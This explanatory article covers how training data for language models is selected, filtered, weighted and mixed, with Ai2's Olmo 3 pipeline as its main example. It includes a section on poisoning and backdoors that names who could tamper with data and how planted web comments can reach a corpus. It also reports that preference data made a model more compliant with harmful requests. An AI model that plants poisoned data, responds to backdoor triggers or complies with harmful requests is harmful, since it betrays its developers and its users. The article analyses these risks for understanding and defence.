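# How AI training data is selected, weighted and documented, and how it can be manipulated

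## How training data is chosen, weighted and prepared

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this from training data, which for a current model runs to trillions of tokens. Its knowledge and behavior depend heavily on what that data contained.

Developers decide which sources to collect, which documents to discard, how often to repeat the rest and in what order to show them to the model. Selection means deciding which of the available data to train on. Weighting means deciding how much each source or example counts, usually by setting how often training draws on it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, distinguish selection, which typically judges single documents, from mixing, which gives a weight to a whole source. The full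 set of weights, which must add up to 100%, is called the mixture.

Most developers don't publish the details of how they choose, weight and prepare training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is an exception. Its Olmo 3 release of 20 November 2025 included the training data and code as well as the finished language models. The accompanying paper, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes almost step by step how the data collection, Dolma 3, was built. Commercial developers may well work differently, but outsiders can't trace a web page through their pipelines in the same way.

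### Pretraining and post-training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token more probable. Ai2 built Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and prepared about 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. A shorter stage, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens that Ai2 picked to improve mathematics, programming and question answering. A final stage adds 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, so that the model can handle long inputs. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, describes the same sequence of stages for the institute's newest small models, with 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for each of the two later stages.

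The pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour with much smaller datasets. For Olmo 3, this began with example prompts and good responses for the model to imitate. Preference training followed, using pairs of responses, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and rewards make successful ones more likely. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days needed to produce the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

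### One web page on its way into Olmo 3

Suppose a gardener publishes a page on pruning apple trees, with a comment section. The table shows how many web documents remain after each main step of the pipeline.

| Step | Documents left | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling, 2013 to 2024 | 252.6 billion | Site owners and Common Crawl |
| Rules and language filter | 38.7 billion | Ai2, mostly with rules from older datasets |
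| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | Ai2 |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion | Ai2 |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Ai2 |
| Quality cut and mixing | 3.15 billion | Ai2, through its choice of model texts and tests |

The first step is crawling, in which a program visits web pages and stores copies. Ai2 took 104 collections from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that runs such a program. The gardener can keep the crawler out with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Otherwise, Common Crawl's method of finding pages determines whether the gardener's site is collected. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they fetch first. Orr cites earlier research in which such decisions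 led to too much text from older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

Next, a program turns the page's code into plain text. Ai2 used Resiliparse, which drops menus and other boilerplate but may also drop some of the content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues replaced the comments on copies of real pages with their own text, and Resiliparse kept 71.9% of the replacements. Automatically placed advertisements never reached the plain text.

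The rule-based filters then do most of the discarding. Rules against very short and very long documents removed 103.4 billion, about 40% of the crawl. Rules against too many symbols removed 22%, and rules against repetition within a page 12.5%. A list of banned words in web addresses, which targets spam and adult sites, took out under 1%. The language filter keeps a page only if a small classifier gives at least a 65% probability that it is in English. That step removed just 6.2 billion documents, but the figure does not measure how much of the crawl was in other languages, because each document counts against the first rule it fails. (Even this unusually full account does not quite balance: the losses for the single steps add up to about 217 billion, some three billion more than the drop in the table.)

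Ai2 took most of these rules from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which had adopted them from RefinedWeb, a dataset made for the Falcon models. A threshold chosen for one model can therefore determine what later models are trained on. Nvidia's researchers reported in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) that the conventional filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that a separate classifier had rated as high quality, and they stopped applying the filters to such text. Ai2 acknowledged in the documentation of its first corpus, *Dolma* (2024), that filters of this kind "select text according to criteria that are inherently ideological".

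Ai2 removes duplicates in three passes. The first uses a short fingerprint of each text to find exact copies, and keeps one arbitrarily. The second treats two documents as near copies if the number of three-token sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either, is about 0.8 or more. Ai2 keeps the version with the latest crawl date, so a lightly edited page replaces its older version. The third pass cuts passages of 500 or more bytes that recur across documents.

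Removing duplicate copies of a page also removes the information that people copied it often. Ettinger and colleagues regard frequent copying as a weak sign of quality. They discard this information deliberately so that they can later reintroduce repetition according to their own measure.

That measure is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. Ai2 trained it on positive and negative examples. The positive examples were conversations with chatbots, synthetic examples written for training assistants, and answers from an internet forum where people explain things simply. The negative examples were a sample of ordinary filtered web text. The classifier therefore scores documents by how closely they resemble an explanation or a helpful chat, which tends to favor a pruning guide over a poem. A second classifier sorts documents into 24 topics with about 76% accuracy.

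Within each topic, Ai2 ranks the documents from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and sets the number of copies by a curve. Below a rank of 0.4 the number is zero. Above it, the number of copies at rank x is

f(x) = C · (x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)).

A computer searches for values of C, p and λ that make the area under the curve equal the tokens wanted from the topic divided by the tokens available. The best group of documents may appear no more than seven times on average. Repeating good documents is called upsampling. In Ettinger and colleagues' example, the top 5% of a topic appears seven times and the bottom 40% is left out.

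Mixing means deciding how many tokens the training data should have from each topic. Ai2 trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mixture, and scored them on a set of tests. From the scores it fitted a formula for each test that predicts the result of any mixture, and then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The resulting mixture had much larger shares of science, mathematics, technology and software development, and a smaller combined share of the remaining topics, including home and hobbies. The choice of tests indirectly determines these shares. When Ettinger and colleagues searched for the best mixture for mathematics tests alone, or for programming tests alone, the procedure returned a different one each time.

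The last decision is the order in which the model reads the data. Ai2 holds back small, valuable sources and exercise-like material for midtraining, where they make up a larger part of what the model reads. Sources labelled synthetic supply about 57% of the midtraining tokens, and much of their text was written or rewritten by other AI models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Order can also determine whether the model reads a document at all. Ai2 stopped pretraining the larger Olmo 3 at 5.5 trillion tokens, so the model never read roughly 7% of the prepared mixture.

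About one in eighty of the crawled web documents ends up contributing to the mixture, though a large part of the rest were copies. Ettinger and colleagues say the published mixtures are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

### Weights and passes

A weight means little without the size of the source. One complete reading of a source during training is a pass, or epoch, and the number of passes follows from three figures:

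passes = (weight × total training tokens) / source size

OpenAI published all three figures for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), when developers still commonly disclosed their full mixtures. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl had 410 billion tokens and a weight of 60%, so the formula gives 0.6 × 300 / 410, or about 0.44 passes, which means the model trained on less than half of it. Wikipedia had only 3 billion tokens and a weight of 3%, so the model made three passes over it.

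| GPT-3 source | Tokens | Weight | Passes by the formula | Passes as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Rounding explains the gap for Wikipedia, where a difference of half a billion tokens changes the result considerably. It can't explain the gap for WebText2, because a weight that rounds to 22% and a size that rounds to 19 billion tokens give at least about 3.3 passes, not 2.9. One of the printed figures is probably wrong.

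OpenAI chose its dataset weights by judgement. It sampled the datasets it "view[ed] as higher-quality" more often and accepted some overfitting, in which the model learns repeated text too closely. Chen and colleagues describe simpler rules. Proportional weighting gives each source a weight equal to its share of the tokens, so every source gets the same number of passes. Temperature sampling raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With T = 2, two sources that hold 90% and 10% of the tokens get weights of 75% and 25%, and the smaller one gets 2.5 times as many passes as under proportional weighting. Developers of multilingual models commonly use temperature sampling to keep languages with little text from nearly disappearing from the training mix.

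For Olmo 3, dividing the tokens in the final mixture by the tokens in the pool gives the average number of passes:

| Olmo 3 source | Tokens in pool | Weight in mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
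| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

OpenAI repeated Wikipedia about three times when training GPT-3, but Olmo 3's pretraining included less than one full pass over it. Mathematics and code are now repeated instead. The figure of 0.55 for Common Crawl is an average that covers documents the model never trained on and others it trained on seven times.

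### How the data can go wrong

A developer can publish its training data and still not foresee the data's effects. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that its published preference data had improved the general abilities of its Olmo model but also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire could do this because the data was public.

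A developer can also steer a model deliberately without disclosing it. It could add its critics' websites to the list of banned addresses, or train the model five times on a friendly newspaper's articles. Everyone involved would have the authority to do this, and every document would be genuine. Orr argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why that material was included, so a list of sources would not expose the choice either.

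Tampering is different because the people responsible for the model have not agreed to it. Someone changes the data, its selection, its weights or its order without authority, or hides the change from them. Poisoning is tampering that adds or alters training examples in order to change what the model does. If the new behaviour appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present in the input, it is a backdoor. Quite a few parties have an opportunity:

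- Web authors control their own pages, and many can post on other people's. Graf and colleagues detected comment systems on 3.4% of the pages they scanned, and estimate that an attempt on a random crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. A planted page that scores in the top 5% for quality could then appear several times over.
- Data suppliers hand over collections that few buyers or users read. Ai2 found complete test sections of public benchmarks inside midtraining sources, with much of the overlap in datasets it had reused from others. That was probably carelessness and not an attack, but deliberate additions could travel the same way.
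- Employees and contractors can alter a threshold, a blocklist or a weight. Reading the documents would not reveal this, because no document has changed.
- Intruders who obtain an employee's access can do the same, or replace files between two steps.
- AI systems now prepare much of the data. For Olmo 3, Google's Gemma 3 models flagged PDFs with private information for removal, and OpenAI models labelled topics and wrote worked solutions. A bias in such a model, planted or accidental, could enter the data without any person having chosen it.

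Different evidence bears on each of these, and no one kind covers them all. Theory predicts how a source's weight should affect what a model learns, as far as the theory's assumptions hold. In controlled experiments, researchers train models that differ only in one part of their data, so they can tell what caused a difference in behaviour, but they can usually do this only with models much smaller than commercial ones. Researchers who study real corpora and deployed models may find strange text in a corpus and strange answers from a chatbot but be unable to connect the two. Legal texts, such as the EU and Californian rules that require summaries of training data, establish what developers must document. An audit of the published summaries can identify missing or vague answers, but finding a false one requires testing it against the data, the model or at least the developer's other figures,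 as when the passes formula is applied to the GPT-3 table.

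## What theory predicts about the weight given to each source

Pretraining works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. If the text comes from several sources, the quantity to minimise is

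L(θ) = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, Lₖ(θ) is the average loss on source k, and wₖ is that source's weight.

Filtering and repetition both set these weights. A discarded document has a weight of zero, and one included seven times has seven times the weight of a document that appears once. The quality curve that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 is in effect a long list of such weights. The formula treats a seventh copy like any other text, although the copy contains nothing new. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as useful as the same amount of fresh text, with diminishing returns after that.

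### The same sources can produce different models

Suppose a model has only one parameter and has to predict one number, the percentage of an apple tree's branches to cut in winter. Gardening manuals recommend 10% on average, and forum posts recommend 30%. (Both figures are invented.) With squared loss, Lₖ(θ) is the average of (θ − x)² over the recommendations x in source k. That equals (θ − mₖ)² plus a constant, where mₖ is the source's mean. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best answer:

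θ* = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂

With weights of 0.9 for the manuals and 0.1 for the forum, the model's answer is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12%. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16%. Both models trained on the same documents from the same two sources, so someone who knows only the list of sources can tell that the answer lies between 10% and 30%, but not where in that range. The answer moves by the change in weight times the gap between the two means, so the weights matter most where the means are furthest apart.

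In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the next-token probabilities that minimise a language model's weighted loss are a weighted average of the probabilities that would be best for each source alone. Each source's coefficient in this average is proportional to the source's weight times the frequency of the preceding text in that source.

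If the manuals have a weight of 0.9 and the forum has a weight of 0.1, and the words "when pruning an apple tree" are ten times as frequent in the forum as in the manuals, the forum's coefficient is (0.1 × 10) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), or about 53%. A source with a small weight can therefore dominate the answers on its own subject. If a phrase occurs in only one source, that source's coefficient is 100% however small its weight. This is one reason to expect that a rare trigger phrase could work as a backdoor, although the phrase would still have to appear in the training data often enough for a real model to learn it.

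The theorem describes an ideal predictor with no limit on what it can learn. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, add such a limit. They assume that a model can learn only a limited number of skills, and that sources share basic skills, such as grammar, but differ in specialised ones. Raising one source's weight then makes the model learn more of that source's specialised skills and fewer of the others'. The loss on a source therefore depends on all the weights, not just its own.

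Experiments confirm that the weights matter in practice. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of the same 17 sources. The models' scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5% on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, but only from 32.4% to 33.9% on Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Chance will explain some of the gap between the best and worst of 64 runs, though probably not most of the 14.6 points on Lambada.

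Models trained on the same number of tokens from each source can still perform differently. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general-knowledge text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. They varied only the order of the text and the weight given to its loss. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

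| Use of the same token counts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78% | 0.76% |
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45% | 36.62% |
| Both mixed throughout | 31.40% | 27.67% |
| Both mixed, with the mathematics loss counted double | 32.27% | 38.59% |

The weighted objective has no term for the order of the text, because it describes parameters that minimise the loss on all the text at once. Real training stops before reaching that minimum, and training on later text can partly overwrite what the model learned earlier. Counting the mathematics loss double gives it a larger weight in the formula, but a table of token counts would not show this.

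### The influence of a single example

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example had a slightly different weight. In the formulation that *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses, a researcher adds a small extra weight ε to an example z and considers which parameters would then minimise

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where J is the average loss over all the training data and L(z, θ) is the loss on the example. In the pruning model, the answer moves by about ε times the difference between the example and the current answer. Suppose the training data consists of 100 equally weighted documents with an average of 12%, and someone adds one that recommends 60%. The extra weight is 1/100, so the predicted shift is 0.48 percentage points. Actual retraining gives 0.475.

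For a model with many parameters, the influence of a training example z on a query z′, such as an answer that a researcher wants to trace, is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on z fastest, and ∇L(z′) is the same for the query. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the effect in directions where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. A large positive score means that more weight on z would lower the loss on the query and so make that answer more likely.

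The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, from which the loss rises in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. The loss is often flat or falling in some directions, and developers rarely train until it stops improving. When the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. Researchers can repair the formula by adding a constant to the curvature, but this changes what it estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the score for a neural network is better read as the trained model's response to extra weight on an example than as a prediction of how the model would change if retrained without that example.

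H is also far too large to compute for a language model. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation to reach models of that size, but they covered only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. They found that influence was spread over many passages. They also acknowledged that influence functions match real retraining poorly.

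Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores at least identify the right kind of text. They removed all the sentences with a certain property from the training data, retrained a small model, and kept the test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. If the scores work, the removed sentences should rank high for those items. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. For facts, where a sentence counted only if it mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences mentioned one half and may have helped the model too. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", all the top results of a plain keyword search were relevant, compared with 30% for the best influence method. The keyword search did worse on most other items.

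The models were small and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not hold for large models. I would still treat influence scores as tentative until checked by retraining.

 Computing them also requires the model's parameters and its training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

### How developers choose the weights

Chen and colleagues describe choosing weights as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture, and the outer problem is to find the mixture that produces the model with the lowest loss on validation text held out of training. An exact solution would take a full training run for every candidate mixture, so developers experiment with small proxy models.

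Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used two proxy models with 280 million parameters each to choose the mixture for a model with 8 billion. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the first small model, the reference model, with default weights.
2. Train the second small model and adjust the weights as it learns. At each step, compute its excess loss on every source, which is its loss minus the reference model's loss, with negative values for single tokens set to zero. Multiply each source's weight by e raised to its excess loss, and rescale the weights to add up to 1, with a tiny minimum share for every source.
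3. Average the weights over the whole of step 2 and train the large model from scratch on that mixture.

If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0, one update moves the weights to about 62% and 38%. The method compares the two small models' losses because a high loss alone may only mean that the text is unpredictable, like a list of random numbers. Both models do badly on such text, so its excess loss stays low. A high excess loss suggests that the second model has not yet learned something it could learn from the source.

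Xie and colleagues applied the method to the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. The weight of its general web text rose from 11% to 61%, and the weight of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tests rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the accuracy of a model trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer training steps. But when they used proxy models with one billion parameters, the largest increase went to a different web source, so the method evidently does not find a single correct mixture.

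RegMix, a method from Liu and colleagues, works like Ai2's search for the Olmo 3 mixture and uses many tiny models where DoReMi uses two. Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with one million parameters each on random mixtures, then fitted a regression model that predicts the loss on web text. Such a regression model can evaluate a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and used the result to train a large model.

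This only works if a mixture that ranks high for tiny models also ranks high for large ones. Liu and colleagues checked this with their 64 larger models, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) reanalysed the small runs and found that several sources that looked weak by themselves lowered the loss in combination with web text. The value of a source therefore depends on the other sources in the mixture.

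Data mixing laws replace the general regression model with a specific formula. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- Lᵢ is the predicted loss on validation text from source i.
- rⱼ is the share of source j in the mixture.
- cᵢ is the part of the loss that stays the same whatever the mixture.
- kᵢ sets the size of the part that the mixture can change.
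- tᵢⱼ measures how the share of source j affects the loss on source i. A negative value means that more of source j lowers the loss, and a positive value means that it raises it.

For example, suppose cᵢ = 2, kᵢ = 1 and tᵢᵢ = −2, and the other sources have no effect. Raising source i's share from 10% to 30% lowers its loss from 2.82 to 2.55. Raising the share further, to 50%, lowers the loss only to 2.37.

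Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of three sources and tested it on eight others. For program code, the average error was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. In an independent check in *Aioli* (2024), the formula accounted for 99.1% of the variation in loss on average across six settings. A fitted formula applies to only one model size and training length, so Ye and colleagues combined it with scaling laws, which predict how the loss falls as models and training runs grow. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

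*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of setting the mixture weights, using models with one billion parameters. The average score on 13 tests was 44.8% with weights chosen by people, 47.1% with DoReMi, 47.4% with RegMix, and 48.4% with the paper's own extension of RegMix, which changes the mixture five times during training. In this comparison, the gain from replacing the human weights with any of the automatic methods was larger than the differences among those methods.

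### Why small experiments can recommend the wrong mixture

Zhou and colleagues identified a problem with extrapolating from short training runs. If an experiment uses a sixteenth of the tokens but keeps the whole source, training at the same weight makes only a sixteenth as many passes over that source. A small, high-quality source then looks better than it will at full scale, because the short run ends before repetition does any harm.

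One experiment mixed WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with a large web crawl. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture had 15% WikiText, or about five passes through the dataset. In a short run with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText. That was about two passes, but the same mixture would have required 32 passes in the full run.

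The correction is to shrink the sources along with the run. If T is the number of tokens in the full run, w the weight, n the size of the source and S the factor by which both shrink, the number of passes stays the same:

((T/S) × w) / (n/S) = (T × w) / n

With this correction, the short run's recommendation was off by 10 percentage points instead of 85. Developers can also get close without the correction by running experiments of several lengths and extrapolating the trend, but two lengths used 19% of the full token budget and four used 94%. The correction made the short run's prediction worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes over the source in the full run, and the shrunken source had too little distinct text for it to learn from. Even the largest models and runs in these experiments were far below commercial scale.

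Zhou and colleagues know of no published method for predicting mixtures that accounts for the number of passes over each source. A developer who copies published weights into a longer run may therefore get a worse model, even if the sources are identical.

### What the methods optimise

All of these methods predict loss or benchmark scores, not whether a model will be honest, lean towards one political side or help with a dangerous request. In the pruning example, a developer whose validation text recommends 12% on average would arrive at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, whether or not 12% is good advice for apple trees. The validation text therefore affects the model's answers even though the model never trains on it.

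A developer could in principle fit a regression like RegMix's to a score for honesty or political slant, but a model with one million parameters probably writes too poorly for anyone to score its answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that too much weight on narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training. The loss formulas cannot be used to estimate by how much, so researchers have to train models on different data, for example with different shares of text on one topic, and compare how they behave.

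## Experiments on developers' choices of data

Training several models from scratch that differ only in their data is expensive. In the experiments on text about AI described below, each model had 6.9 billion parameters and took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips. Some researchers can therefore afford only one model per condition. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes a full sweep over pretraining mixtures as computationally prohibitive and uses a small artificial world instead.

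### Filtering for quality

Two datasets from 2024 set the pattern for today's quality filters. *DataComp-LM* used a fast word-based classifier, and most of its experiments on the classifier varied the positive examples. The resulting dataset kept about 1% of the Common Crawl text. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers of FineWeb-Edu instead collected 450,000 ratings of web pages from Llama 3 70B, on a scale from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings and dropped pages that scored below 3, which removed about 92% of the original FineWeb dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

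*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different filtering methods on models with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, the models scored 29.88% with FineWeb, 31.98% with the DataComp-LM pipeline and 32.14% with the paper's own pipeline. The lead over DataComp-LM is smaller than the sampling error on a test of about 14,000 questions. The pipelines differed more in how much data they kept. The paper's pipeline got 50 billion usable tokens from a single Common Crawl collection, while DataComp-LM's got 40 billion.

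Such filters either keep a page or drop it. For Olmo 3, Ai2 instead varied the number of copies, and Ettinger and colleagues tested whether this improved results. They trained five models with one billion parameters each on 100 billion tokens. Four were trained only on the best-scoring documents, repeated as often as a run of 4.51 trillion tokens would require. The fifth was trained on more copies of better documents. The scores are in bits per byte, which measure how improbable the correct answers are according to the model, so lower is better.

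| Documents used | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| More copies of better documents | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Weighting beat plain selection in every column. In mathematics and code, the gain was larger than any difference between the four cutoffs. A stricter cutoff did not reliably help. Keeping only the top 5% gave the best of the four results in mathematics and the worst in question answering, perhaps because the model trained on the same documents about eleven times.

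Ettinger and colleagues also kept the sources fixed and changed only their shares. A mixture tuned for mathematics lowered the mathematics score from 0.719 to 0.586 (lower is better), and one tuned for code lowered the code score from 0.592 to 0.481. The compromise mixture that Ai2 developed for Olmo 3 scored 0.617 on mathematics and 0.489 on code. Surprisingly, the mathematics mixture also beat the compromise on question answering, 0.979 to 0.995. Ai2 built the compromise in stages and kept earlier choices fixed as new sources became available, so the search may have missed better mixtures.

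### More computing power favors looser filters

All of these comparisons fix the amount of training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) removed that limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter, a check for common English words, kept 50.4% of the sample, and the full DataComp-LM pipeline kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, in most cases until further training stopped helping, and measured the models' loss on three collections of cleaner text.

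The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the raw sample than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw sample than on any of the five. Mohri and colleagues then added documents whose words they had shuffled. Given enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled text than without it, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. Their explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that.

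A shortage of data explains part of this result. The strictest filter leaves about 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens makes nearly 800 passes over them, compared with 16 over the raw sample. A commercial developer with trillions of filtered tokens would repeat its data far less. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on the data kept by RefinedWeb, a common filter, at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest current pretraining runs, and they extrapolated the estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

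Filtering will probably remain useful for some time, but the best cutoff depends on how much computing power a developer has. A threshold chosen for an older, smaller model may well be too strict. Mohri and colleagues do expect fluent but false text to hurt models of any size. To look for such text, they had GPT-5 mini judge whether web documents that matched exam questions in four subjects supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones.

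### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also filter training data to make a model worse in one area. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from some 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to go on to the second stage, in which a classifier selects which of the rest to remove. The filter used less than 1% as much computing as training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They replaced the removed text by repeating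 some of what remained, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general knowledge and commonsense tests did not noticeably drop.

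The knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models, or trained them further, on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning the knowledge after 10,000 steps, while several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

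Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters more now that models routinely search the web, although, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can find the paper may not need the model. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences that the team tried withstood fine-tuning and information in the prompt together.

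O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology documents to the filtered data, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the weapons questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models and got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Chance is 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not get significantly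 worse.

These figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic describes the models' size only as "medium". Even the unfiltered model scored below 46% on the biology questions, the score from always picking the longest answer, so it may have had little knowledge for the filter to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt could restore, leaving that to future work.

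A good score on a classifier test can mislead. A large model given written instructions was the best of the classifiers tested on synthetic documents. But when it was added as a second check on the real data, the trained models' weapons scores were slightly higher than with no filtering. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. A developer that reports only its filter's accuracy has therefore not shown that the filter changed the model.

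In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) examined how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they removed whole documents. In another, they kept the documents but ignored the model's loss on individual medical tokens, and in some of these runs they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

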